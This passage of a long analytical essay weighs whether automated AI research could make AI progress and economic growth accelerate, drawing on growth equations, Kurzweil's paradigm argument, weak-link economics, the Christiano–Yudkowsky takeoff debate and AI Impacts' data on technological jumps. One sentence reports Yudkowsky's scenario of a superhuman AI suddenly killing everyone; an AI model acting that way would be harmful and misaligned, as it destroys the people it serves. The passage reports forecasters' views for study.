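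The second half is hard to reconcile with the source they cite for it. Bloom and colleagues found that US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. A smaller historical rise would make the contrast even starker, so the possible mistake doesn't help their case. But US growth did not speed up over that period, because the extra effort went into keeping it steady. A huge increase in the number of researchers accelerates progress only if r is high enough, which is why Chan and colleagues also require r to be above 1 for acceleration.

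They are more cautious about the outcome than about the mechanism. They discuss four obstacles: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs. They describe the evidence that AI could overcome these obstacles as preliminary and in places mixed.

### What the argument assumes

Eth and Davidson's acceleration does not require a breakthrough, though one could raise the ceiling or speed up the loop. In the equation, A rises smoothly through the ordinary improvements researchers already make. Davidson and Houlden leave radical new methods and the possibility that current methods stop working out of their model. They note that the most extreme outcomes in both directions are therefore likelier than their results suggest.

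The argument also holds C constant, so it doesn't depend on more chips. It gets stronger if AI systems also improve and produce chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds up the r values of three loops: better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. It puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% with the first loop alone, 75% with the first two and 90% with all three. These are personal judgements that leave out regulation and other human decisions to slow down. Economic growth could add another loop by paying for more research. In a simple simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors.

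Replacing L with C × A is the most demanding assumption, because it requires AI systems to replace humans in every part of research. While humans still do some of the tasks, making AI systems twice as efficient doesn't double research output. Because of Thorstad's bottleneck, research gets at most ten times faster if a tenth of the work is left to humans.

That tenfold limit assumes that more work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which it partly can, for example if researchers run many experiments to make up for having less time to choose the best one. With the paper's value for how well tasks substitute for each other, automating nine-tenths of them could raise research output up to about 370-fold if AI labour were practically unlimited. The limit therefore depends heavily on how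 well tasks substitute for each other, which is hard to measure.

Tadepalli also shows that acceleration doesn't require full automation. In his model, the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Progress accelerates if two returns are above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the limit set by the remaining human tasks. If only the supply of AI labour grows fast enough, more and more AI researchers wait for the same few humans. If only the limit rises fast enough, AI systems can do almost every task, but the fixed stock of chips is spread too thinly across those tasks. This replaces the assumption of full automation with the weaker one that automation keeps advancing fast enough.

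Tadepalli's second objection to C × A is that it treats any researcher as replaceable by enough weaker ones. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If he is right, millions of copies of a mediocre AI researcher are worth less than the equation implies, but an improvement in the quality of each copy is worth more. Chan and colleagues themselves cite the greater value of quality as a reason the true r could be higher than the usual estimates.

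The argument also assumes that r stays roughly stable as other conditions change. Economists have tested equations like Jones's on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. The equation must fail at some point, because some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available. Even a small change in its form can change the outcome. Ord considers a case in which the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A) instead of a power of A. Growth then accelerates forever but never becomes infinite at any finite date. The equation's exact form matters less for the next few doublings than for claims about where the process ends.

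### Why other technologies haven't exploded

Sceptics can point out that feedback loops are common. Engineers use computers to design better computers, yet this has never led to runaway progress in computing. If AI is one more technology that helps improve itself, its past progress should already include the effect of the loop, and there is no reason to expect future progress to be different.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reply that a loop produces acceleration only under two conditions. People must be able to turn the output into more of the input, and doubling the cumulative input must more than double the output. Computer chips meet the second condition. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that the price of computation has halved about five to seven times with each doubling of cumulative research spending (an r of five to seven), though they warn that these may be somewhat too high. Even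 an r of 5 would mean very rapid acceleration if cheaper chips automatically became more chip researchers. But cheaper chips only helped people design the next ones, and companies had to pay for more staff to keep up the pace. Chips therefore failed the first condition, and the industry progressed quickly without an explosion.

Both conditions held for a long time as the human population grew. More people could farm more land, and they came up with better ways of farming, so food production more than doubled when the population did. The extra food fed more people. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, the population took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, then 660 years to reach 800 million, 140 to reach 1.6 billion, 60 to reach 3.2 billion and 40 to reach 6.4 billion.

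This is a counterexample to the claim that feedback loops never accelerate, but it also supports the sceptics' warning about extrapolation. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, even though the world now produces more food and goods than ever, because people no longer turn extra output into extra children. The first condition stopped holding long before the planet ran out of room. An AI loop could also stall well below its ceiling, for instance if companies or governments decide to limit it.

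Chan and colleagues attribute the difference between AI and earlier technologies to how much of the work AI systems could take over. A better chip design tool speeds up one part of chip research, whereas AI systems may come to do nearly all of AI research, so each improvement would speed up nearly all of the process. As long as AI systems mainly assist human researchers, AI is closer to the chip industry than to the C × A equation. Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, but they think the newest systems are probably getting close.

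## The case that new breakthroughs keep renewing progress

A feedback loop that only refines existing methods stops producing gains once those methods reach their limits. Some forecasters think AI as a field will avoid diminishing returns, even though each method runs into them, because researchers will replace each exhausted method with a new one that has more room to improve.

### A succession of S-curves

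The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He uses "paradigm" to mean a general approach to a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip to make computers faster. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, and he argues that the successive curves add up to exponential growth that lasts much longer than any one of them.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would have bought, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, then relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, so he expected computing to keep improving after Moore's law ended, which he thought would happen by 2019. In a podcast interview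 (TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 transcript*), he applies the same argument to current AI. He says that hardware and software together have improved about a million quadrillion times (10^21) since 1939, and that language models couldn't have existed without those gains.

Kurzweil concludes from the chart that computing kept improving after four paradigms were exhausted. He also draws the more ambitious conclusion that growth itself sped up, with computing speed per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

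The years since 2001 fit the first conclusion better than the second. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, puts the growth of computing power per dollar at about 1.5 times a year over six decades, or a doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, it rises about 25,000-fold in the 25 years after Kurzweil's essay. If it had doubled every year, it would have risen about 34-million-fold. An average over six decades can hide changes of pace, but these two figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

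Kurzweil's candidates for the sixth paradigm were three-dimensional chips, nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing. Manufacturers now stack some chips in layers, but silicon integrated circuits still do nearly all of the world's computing. Computing's recent history is therefore better evidence of how far engineers can stretch one paradigm than of how reliably a new one arrives.

### Very fast growth, but not infinite

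In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected growth rates to become extremely large but stay finite. He is famous for predicting a "singularity", but he doesn't use the word in the mathematical sense of a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, compares the singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past although nothing there is infinite. As Ord points out, Kurzweil also favoured the A × log(A) equation, which never reaches infinity. Kurzweil found it hard to explain how a finite world could hold infinite knowledge.

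His main forecast was that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. The figure follows if the pace doubles at the start of every decade. Ten years at twice the 2001 pace, ten at four times and so on, up to ten at 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years of progress. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800.

The essay also contains a mathematical model, which rests on two assumptions:

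computing power per dollar = c₁ × knowledge

rate of growth of knowledge = c₂ × spending × computing power per dollar

Here "knowledge" means knowledge of how to build computers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. With constant spending, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to itself, which gives exponential growth. Kurzweil gets faster than exponential growth by assuming that spending on computers also grows exponentially.

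These equations include neither paradigm shifts nor diminishing returns. Each unit of computation adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. The model therefore describes what happens if a new method always arrives in time, so it can't be evidence that one will. The acceleration it describes also isn't self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense, because it depends on spending that keeps rising.

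### The size of each step and the wait for it

The average growth rate is the gain from each breakthrough, including all the refinements that follow it, divided by the wait for that breakthrough. If the gains and the waits both stay the same, progress continues at a steady pace.

Suppose each new method eventually makes AI four times as capable (two doublings), and the first arrives after two years. The table compares a new method arriving every two years with waits that are each 1.5 times as long as the last. The final column shows how large each gain in capability would have to be to keep growth steady despite the longer waits.

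| Breakthrough | Year, with equal waits | Doublings per year | Year, with lengthening waits | Doublings per year | Step needed for steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4-fold |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.67 | 8-fold |
| Third | 6 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.44 | 23-fold |
| Fourth | 8 | 1 | 16.25 | 0.3 | 108-fold |

If breakthroughs never stop and each is as large as the last, growth still fades when the waits between them keep lengthening. The eighth breakthrough comes in year 98.5 and the ninth around year 150, whereas equal waits would produce 50 in the first century. The case for lasting growth therefore has to show that breakthroughs will get larger or the waits will stay short, not just that researchers will keep finding new methods.

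More generally, suppose each wait between breakthroughs is w times as long as the last, and each breakthrough adds s times as many doublings as the last. The growth rate is then multiplied by s/w from one breakthrough to the next, so it stays constant when s equals w and rises when s is larger.

Shortening the waits between breakthroughs has the most dramatic effect. Ord describes a toy model from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which AI systems do the research that makes computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed makes these systems work twice as fast, which halves the wait for the next doubling. The waits are two years, one year, half a year and so on, so an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. Ord proves that progress in separate steps can become infinite by a fixed date only if the waits shrink towards zero fast enough, however quickly the steps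 grow.

Ord thinks the waits are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. If they stopped shrinking at three months in Solomonoff's example, growth would settle at eight times its initial pace, which would be the very fast but finite growth Kurzweil has in mind.

### Why the waits might stay short

Bloom and colleagues' findings suggest that the waits between breakthroughs should lengthen, since breakthroughs are ideas and researchers find the easier ideas first. Kurzweil gives two reasons to expect otherwise. First, he argues that each generation of technology supplies better tools for finding the next, as when engineers use computers to design computers. Second, he argues in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the pressure to find a new paradigm rises as the limits of the old one become apparent. For example, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still maintain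 the vacuum, transistors replaced the tubes.

Pressure explains why people would search harder, but not why they would succeed. The transistor replaced the vacuum tube because physicists managed to invent it, and the pressure to find a replacement would have been just as great if they had failed.

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998) gives a better reason in *Recombinant Growth*. He treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs and 20 make 190, so doubling the number of ideas more than quadruples the number of pairs. Recombination would restock Thorstad's fishing pond, because researchers can pair every new idea with all the old ones. In AI, for example, reasoning models combine language models with reinforcement learning.

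Combinations don't produce breakthroughs until somebody tests them. A laboratory that can test 45 pairs a year gets through the first set in a year but needs more than four years for the second. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn promising ideas into usable ones, rather than the supply of ideas. If he is right, waits stay short only while the capacity for testing keeps growing, so recombination still requires more researchers, experiments or computing power.

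Charles Jones, whose equation the last section used, asks how much the extra combinations are worth. His *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) treats each combination as a draw from a probability distribution. Most combinations are mediocre, a few are very good, and progress depends on the best one found so far. Ten ideas can form 2^10, or about a thousand, combinations of any size, and 20 ideas can form 2^20, or about a million.

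If the values of the combinations follow an exponential distribution, in which very good ones are extremely rare, the best of K draws is on average about ln(K) + 0.58 times as good as the average draw. The best of a thousand is then about 7.5 times as good as the average, and the best of a million about 14.4 times, so a thousandfold increase in combinations doesn't quite double the value of the best one.

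Jones shows that this is enough to sustain exponential growth. In the simplest version of his model, the best combination improves by about 2% a year if the number of ideas grows by 2% a year. That supports the claim that progress can continue, but gives no reason to expect it to accelerate.

The result would change if excellent combinations were less rare. Under a power law, for example, the best combination might improve with the square root of K, so a thousandfold increase in combinations would make it about 32 times better. Nobody knows which distribution describes ideas in AI research. Both calculations also assume that researchers have tested every combination, which becomes impossible long before they have a hundred ideas.

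### Whether intelligence is prone to jumps

Longer waits between breakthroughs wouldn't slow progress if the breakthroughs grew enough to compensate. One argument for expecting large breakthroughs in AI comes from human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, only about 0.2% of the history of life. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts. Yet humans have built cities and spacecraft, and no other ape has done anything comparable. If a small biological change had such large effects, a modest improvement in an AI system might too.

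The research group AI Impacts examines this reasoning in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. The group answers that evolution selected for surviving and getting on with others in the short term, not for science or engineering, and by that standard it is unclear that early humans were far ahead of their relatives. Someone who had set out to breed apes for science might have produced a chimp-sized brain that could do it only somewhat worse than a human can. AI developers do deliberately pursue the abilities they want, so they should pass through many intermediate stages.

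This is a good reply, but it assumes that developers can train directly for the abilities that matter. They train language models largely to predict text, and then to do well on tasks that are easy to score. Lambert argued that neither is the same as doing useful research. If research ability is partly a by-product of training, it could improve suddenly even while the scores developers track rise smoothly.

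AI Impacts also questions whether individual intelligence explains human success. Language lets people pass on what they discover, so the decisive change may have been in how groups learn. In that case, the comparison with apes is weak evidence about the effect of making a single AI system slightly smarter, but it might be evidence for a jump when AI systems begin to build on one another's discoveries. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that machines have a large advantage in sharing what they learn. His team spent years teaching one computer to recognise speech, and any other computer could then download the result in seconds.

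Another version of the argument concerns brain size alone. If tripling brain size gave humans so much, adding hardware to an AI system might bring similarly large gains. AI Impacts replies that developers would have noticed such a cheap way to improve their systems, and would already be using enormous amounts of hardware by the time they neared human-level AI. This is consistent with what has happened so far. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, so any gains from scale have arrived over many steps.

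Finally, intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, which researchers might discover all at once. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things before, but large jumps have been rare. The group found none of these arguments compelling, but it called the question open and listed evidence that would change its mind. It last updated the analysis in 2020, before language models became widely used.

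### Milestones chosen in hindsight

Kurzweil's argument also covers the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. He says major changes once took billions of years and now take only a few years, and that the time between them halves every decade.

This pattern could come from the way people remember history. Someone asked to list the most important inventions might choose ones from 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 years ago, because recent inventions are more familiar and the less important of them haven't yet been forgotten. The gaps between them are 700, 200, 70 and 20 years, so change seems to be accelerating towards the present. A person making such a list in 1900 would have seen the same pattern leading up to 1900.

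If paradigm shifts came every three years in 2001 and the gap between them has halved every decade since, as Kurzweil claimed it would, they should now come about every six months. Whether they do depends almost entirely on what counts as a paradigm shift, and his essay gives no rule that would let two people produce the same list.

The computing chart is stronger evidence because it plots a measured quantity. Critics have asked whether Kurzweil picked machines that fit the curve. He responds in Edge by asking whether anyone can name a device from 1995 that could compete with one from 2001, and says adding more machines only makes the separate S-curves easier to see. That is a fair defence of the chart, but it gives no reason to treat computing as representative of technology in general.

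*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that he leaves out technologies that don't fit his law. One commenter gives the example of transport, which they say has made no meaningful progress in four decades. Passenger planes today are slower than Concorde, which stopped flying in 2003. Another commenter replies that engineers could probably build a faster airliner but that it would have no market, and that driving has become much safer. Even if that explanation is right, transport is a counterexample to the idea that a new paradigm always continues the old trend. Speed stopped improving before it reached a physical limit because the next step wasn't worth its cost, and engineers improved other things instead.

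### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, disputed Kurzweil's timetable for AI. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes the core of their argument, the complexity brake that Lambert later borrowed. They base it on neuroscience, where scientists find more variation among the brain's parts the closer they look. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves allow for rare, unexpected insights that change the course of a science. But they don't think such insights add up to steady acceleration. According to a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of readings, fundamental shifts of this kind don't support progress in the style of Moore's law.

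Allen and Greaves accept that large steps happen but think the waits between them are long and unpredictable. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complains that they cite only his 2001 essay and ignore the arguments in his 2005 book. He also argues that the brain's design can't be as complicated as they suggest, because the genome has to contain it. He estimates that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which relate to the brain. The brain's huge number of connections must then come from simpler patterns repeated many times and from learning.

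His answer shows that the brain's design is compact, but a compact design can still be very hard to work out. Kurzweil's example of the Human Genome Project is more relevant to the brake. Critics calculated at the start that the project would take thousands of years at the speed of the existing equipment, but it finished slightly ahead of its 15-year schedule. Better tools can make a hard problem much faster to solve, although the genome scientists knew exactly what they had to measure.

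AI developers have since bypassed much of this dispute. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the article's three routes to software for human-level AI: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Language models came from the third route, with little help from detailed brain science. The brake on neuroscience therefore held AI back less than Allen and Greaves expected. AI research itself could still get harder with each advance, but that is the ordinary case for diminishing returns.

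### New paradigms in a 2026 forecast

*From AGI to ASI* gives new paradigms a smaller role than Kurzweil does. The report describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Genewein and colleagues discuss four ways to get there from human-level AI: scaling up current methods, finding new paradigms, connecting many AI systems into collectives, and using AI to improve AI. Several could happen at once, so progress needn't wait for a new paradigm. But they also think current methods could reach their natural limits by the end of this decade, which would make a new paradigm much more important.

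If progress continues, they suggest expecting a series of transformative changes as AI contributes to breakthroughs across science and technology, rather than one sudden change when human-level AI arrives.

They estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. Multiplied together, these make AI's effective computing power grow about tenfold a year. At that pace, a new paradigm that did the same work with a tenth of the computation would add about one year of ordinary progress, so one such breakthrough per decade would barely change the trend.

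If current methods stopped getting more efficient, researchers would need a breakthrough that raises efficiency tenfold about every two years to replace the lost threefold yearly gain. If spending also stopped growing, they would need one about every 14 months. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past efficiency gains to many small changes, so breakthroughs would have to supply gains that have mostly come from gradual refinement.

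## The case that breakthroughs only keep the trend going

Breakthroughs can be essential to progress without making it faster. A past trend already includes the effects of past breakthroughs, so anyone who extends it and then adds something for the next breakthrough counts that breakthrough twice.

Suppose an economy's income per person grows by 22% a decade, or about 2% a year. Each decade, small improvements raise income by 10%, and one breakthrough raises it by another 11%. A forecaster who extends the trend and adds 11% for a coming breakthrough predicts growth of 35% a decade, or 3% a year. But the trend already relies on that breakthrough, and without it growth would fall to about 1% a year.

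### Steady growth through electricity, cars and computers

The main evidence for this view is that US income per person has grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1870. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of an economics journal, quotes Charles Jones's list of breakthroughs from that period, which includes electrification, the internal combustion engine, aeroplanes, vacuum tubes, antibiotics, transistors, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet. Many of these are general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy. Some also automated part of research, for example through better scientific instruments. Yet Jones sees no sign that any of them changed the long-run growth rate.

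Perhaps the economy needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) calls this the Red Queen theory, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. It fits Bloom and colleagues' finding that US research effort rose 23-fold without speeding up growth. On this theory, AI could be extremely valuable and still only replace the contribution of earlier technologies.

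The list is weaker evidence than it looks. If each such technology had a one in ten chance of raising the long-run growth rate, there would still be about a 39% chance that none of the nine did. Five of the nine also belong to electronics, so the list amounts to fewer than nine independent tests.

### Long delays before the gains

General-purpose technologies have also taken decades to affect growth. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In a 2004 article, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at around 0.4 percentage points a year, about a century after Watt's invention.

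Electricity was also slow to raise productivity. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Factory owners at first used electric motors to turn the shafts and belts that steam engines had turned. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. David credited electrification with about half of the acceleration in US manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

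A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but, as Jones points out, its user isn't 100 million times more productive. Growth in US output per hour roughly doubled for about a decade from the mid-1990s, partly because of information technology, then fell back. A new technology can therefore lift growth for years without changing the long-run rate.

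These delays are better evidence about AI's effect on the economy than about progress in AI itself. A factory owner had to replace buildings and machinery to benefit from electricity, but an AI developer can often use a new training method on existing chips.

### Weak links

Economists call an economy's bottlenecks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

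A translator who spends an hour drafting each document and another hour checking it finishes four in an eight-hour day. If software makes drafting instant, she can spend the whole day checking, but her output only doubles to eight. Most of that gain comes early, since drafting ten times as fast would already let her finish about seven.

She doubles her output only because she can move her time from drafting to checking. If one person drafts, another checks and neither can do the other's job, instant drafting doesn't increase output, because the checker still finishes eight documents a day.

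Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for the whole economy. If machines become infinitely productive at some tasks, then

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's spending that goes to those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, no substitution is possible. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task makes total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

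| Tasks with infinite productivity | Share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all paid labour, standing for cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except a stubborn remainder | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

So free, unlimited software would add only a percent or two to the US economy at the two lower values of σ. For larger shares, the result depends heavily on σ.

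The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so the people and equipment freed by automation don't move to the remaining tasks, just as the drafter and checker can't swap jobs. In the middle row, two-thirds of the economy's resources do the remaining tasks. If the other third could move to those tasks and work equally well, the tasks would get 50% more resources. Output at a σ of 0.3 would then rise by about 78% instead of 19%. The true figure probably lies between the two, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician.

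### Slow acceleration instead of a steady trend

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. But if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in US business between then and 2023 would not have happened, even if the machines already in use had improved just as fast. This supports the idea that a steady trend depends on a stream of new advances.

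The estimate rests on weak data, though. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated and when, and they call this a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in US business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They simulate a future economy in which automation leads to more ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If this continues at the pace of US business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

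So even the slower scenario doesn't predict steady growth. Growth accelerates for at least fifty years because the feedback loop keeps getting stronger, but weak links make the acceleration very gradual. In the version where the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero, growth eventually settles at

long-run growth in income per person = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback through the whole economy. With n at 1% and their estimate of 0.95 for Φ, growth ends up at 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get there. If Φ were 0.9, growth would settle at 9%, and above 1 it would never settle. A small error in Φ therefore makes an enormous difference to the distant future, though much less to the next few decades.

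Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint on growth. Bayesian Investor takes the optimists' side in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicting growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. That is higher than the 13% in the fastest scenario of the draft under discussion because Bayesian Investor expects automation sooner than Jones will consider. The March 2026 draft gives nearly 10% for the same year, with a warning that its numbers may change.

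Growth can also be very fast before weak links stop it. In the table's last row, the economy becomes at least 3.6 times larger even though 5% of it never benefits directly from automation. If that happened over ten years, output would grow by about 14% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) makes this argument against relying on bottlenecks. If AI automates nearly all work, the paper considers growth about ten times faster than today's about as likely as not this century. But it warns against high confidence, because the forecast applies economic models to conditions where nobody has tested them.

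### A slightly worse version comes first

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that even AI powerful enough to transform the world would probably arrive gradually, rather than in a sudden jump that disturbs the trend. His short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, argues that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would have almost as large an impact. The worse version would therefore come first and bring much of the change. Christiano thinks this pattern has held very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

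Christiano makes the claim testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, while the world economy currently grows by about 3%. He therefore expects growth to accelerate enormously, but to pass through intermediate speeds on the way. His argument supports the view that breakthroughs rarely cause sudden jumps, but not the view that the growth rate will stay the same.

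In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published conversation, Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes that similar technology implies similar impact. He accepts that every invention has predecessors, but says a predecessor with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the effect. For instance, nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also says that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, contained little new technology but broke the trend in how well computers played.

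Bitcoin is a poor example of a sudden impact, because its first version had very few users and took years to spread. AlphaGo is a better example, but Christiano explains it by saying that progress is easier where people have spent little money. DeepMind put a large team on a problem that individual programmers had worked on before. He expects companies to invest so heavily in AI that no developer will find such easy gains by the time AI is close to transforming the economy.

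Yudkowsky's stronger objection is about feedback loops, which he again compares to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the chain reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. A tiny improvement in AI might likewise turn a feedback loop that fades into one that keeps growing.

Christiano replies that AI will overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. At that point, AI capability should still take about a year to double, rather than seconds. Suppose human researchers produce one unit of progress a year, while AI systems produce 0.1 units in the first year and triple their output each year after that. Total annual progress goes from 1.1 units to 1.3, 1.9, 3.7 and 9.1. Progress speeds up dramatically within four years, but no single year brings a jump like the one Yudkowsky has in mind. The reply is convincing if AI's contribution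 grows smoothly, but Yudkowsky doubts that it will.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether economic output would show the change. Yudkowsky expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from raising output much. In his main scenario, growth stays near its usual rate until a superhuman AI suddenly kills everyone. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also argues that people rely too much on economic growth to measure AI's progress. If they are right, steady 2% growth would be a poor guide to how close such an AI is. Christiano concedes that his forecast would fail if human gatekeepers held back AI research as a whole. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

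### When the growth rate did change

The US figures start in 1870, after the Industrial Revolution had changed the growth rate. Before that revolution, average incomes had barely risen for centuries, so someone who extended the trend from 1700 would have missed the much faster growth that followed.

Growth had also been accelerating long before then. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer found that for most of history, when the world's population doubled, its growth rate roughly doubled too. He explained this with the same loop between population and technology that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe. As a check, he compared regions that rising seas had cut off after the last ice age. By 1500, those with larger populations generally had more advanced technology.

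The argument from the 2% trend is weaker because US families have become smaller since 1870 as incomes rose. The trend therefore shows what breakthroughs do when the link between output and population is weak. AI could make that link strong again if developers can turn output into more AI researchers. But if bottlenecks keep people essential to research, the years since 1870 are the better guide.

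In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson modeled the same history of world economic growth as three separate eras: hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew about a hundred times faster in each era than in the one before, and became a few hundred times larger during each. He took this as weak evidence that a new era might begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days.

Kremer describes smooth acceleration, while Hanson describes sudden changes between periods of steady growth. The early data can't settle which is right, because the estimates are often thousands of years apart. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied Christiano's test to these estimates, looking for times when the economy doubled without first having doubled over a period up to four times as long. It found two apparent cases, between 10,000 and 4,000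 BC and between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The earlier one roughly matches the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution was gradual by Christiano's test, because growth passed through intermediate speeds, but it still ended the old trend.

The economy has changed era only twice, with farming and industry, so any base rate for another change depends mostly on how people count. Counting by time, two changes in about 12,000 years give a chance of roughly 0.2% per decade. But if a new era comes each time the economy has grown a few hundredfold, or about eight doublings, the chance is about 5% per decade, because world output now doubles roughly every 23 years. Counting by growth seems more sensible, since inventions come from people and resources rather than the passage of time alone. Even so, with only two cases, the true chance could easily be several times higher or lower.

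## How often technologies have jumped, and what followed

The world economy has entered a new era too few times to give a reliable base rate, but individual technologies offer many more cases. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and three co-authors last updated substantially in 2020, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas for single developments that put a trend far ahead of schedule. The trends included the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the skill of chess programs.

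### How to measure a jump

The researchers measured each jump as the years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, minus the years since the previous data point. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new development takes it to 800, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that have passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a field that stagnates for a century and then returns to its earlier trend in a day shows no jump.

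Jumps worth 10 to 100 years of progress count as "moderate", and larger ones count as "large". A jump is "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. Many jumps aren't robust because the earlier data are sparse or noisy. European book production, for example, appears to jump by more than a century of progress four times, but the data points are 50 to 100 years apart, so one of them can easily be a century ahead of the best guess.

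The earlier rate depends on judgement, because for each new data point a researcher decides whether progress so far looks linear or exponential and when the current trend began. Grace (2020) expects the data in *Discontinuous progress in history* to contain errors, but would be surprised if more careful work added or removed more than three of the largest events.

### How many jumps there were

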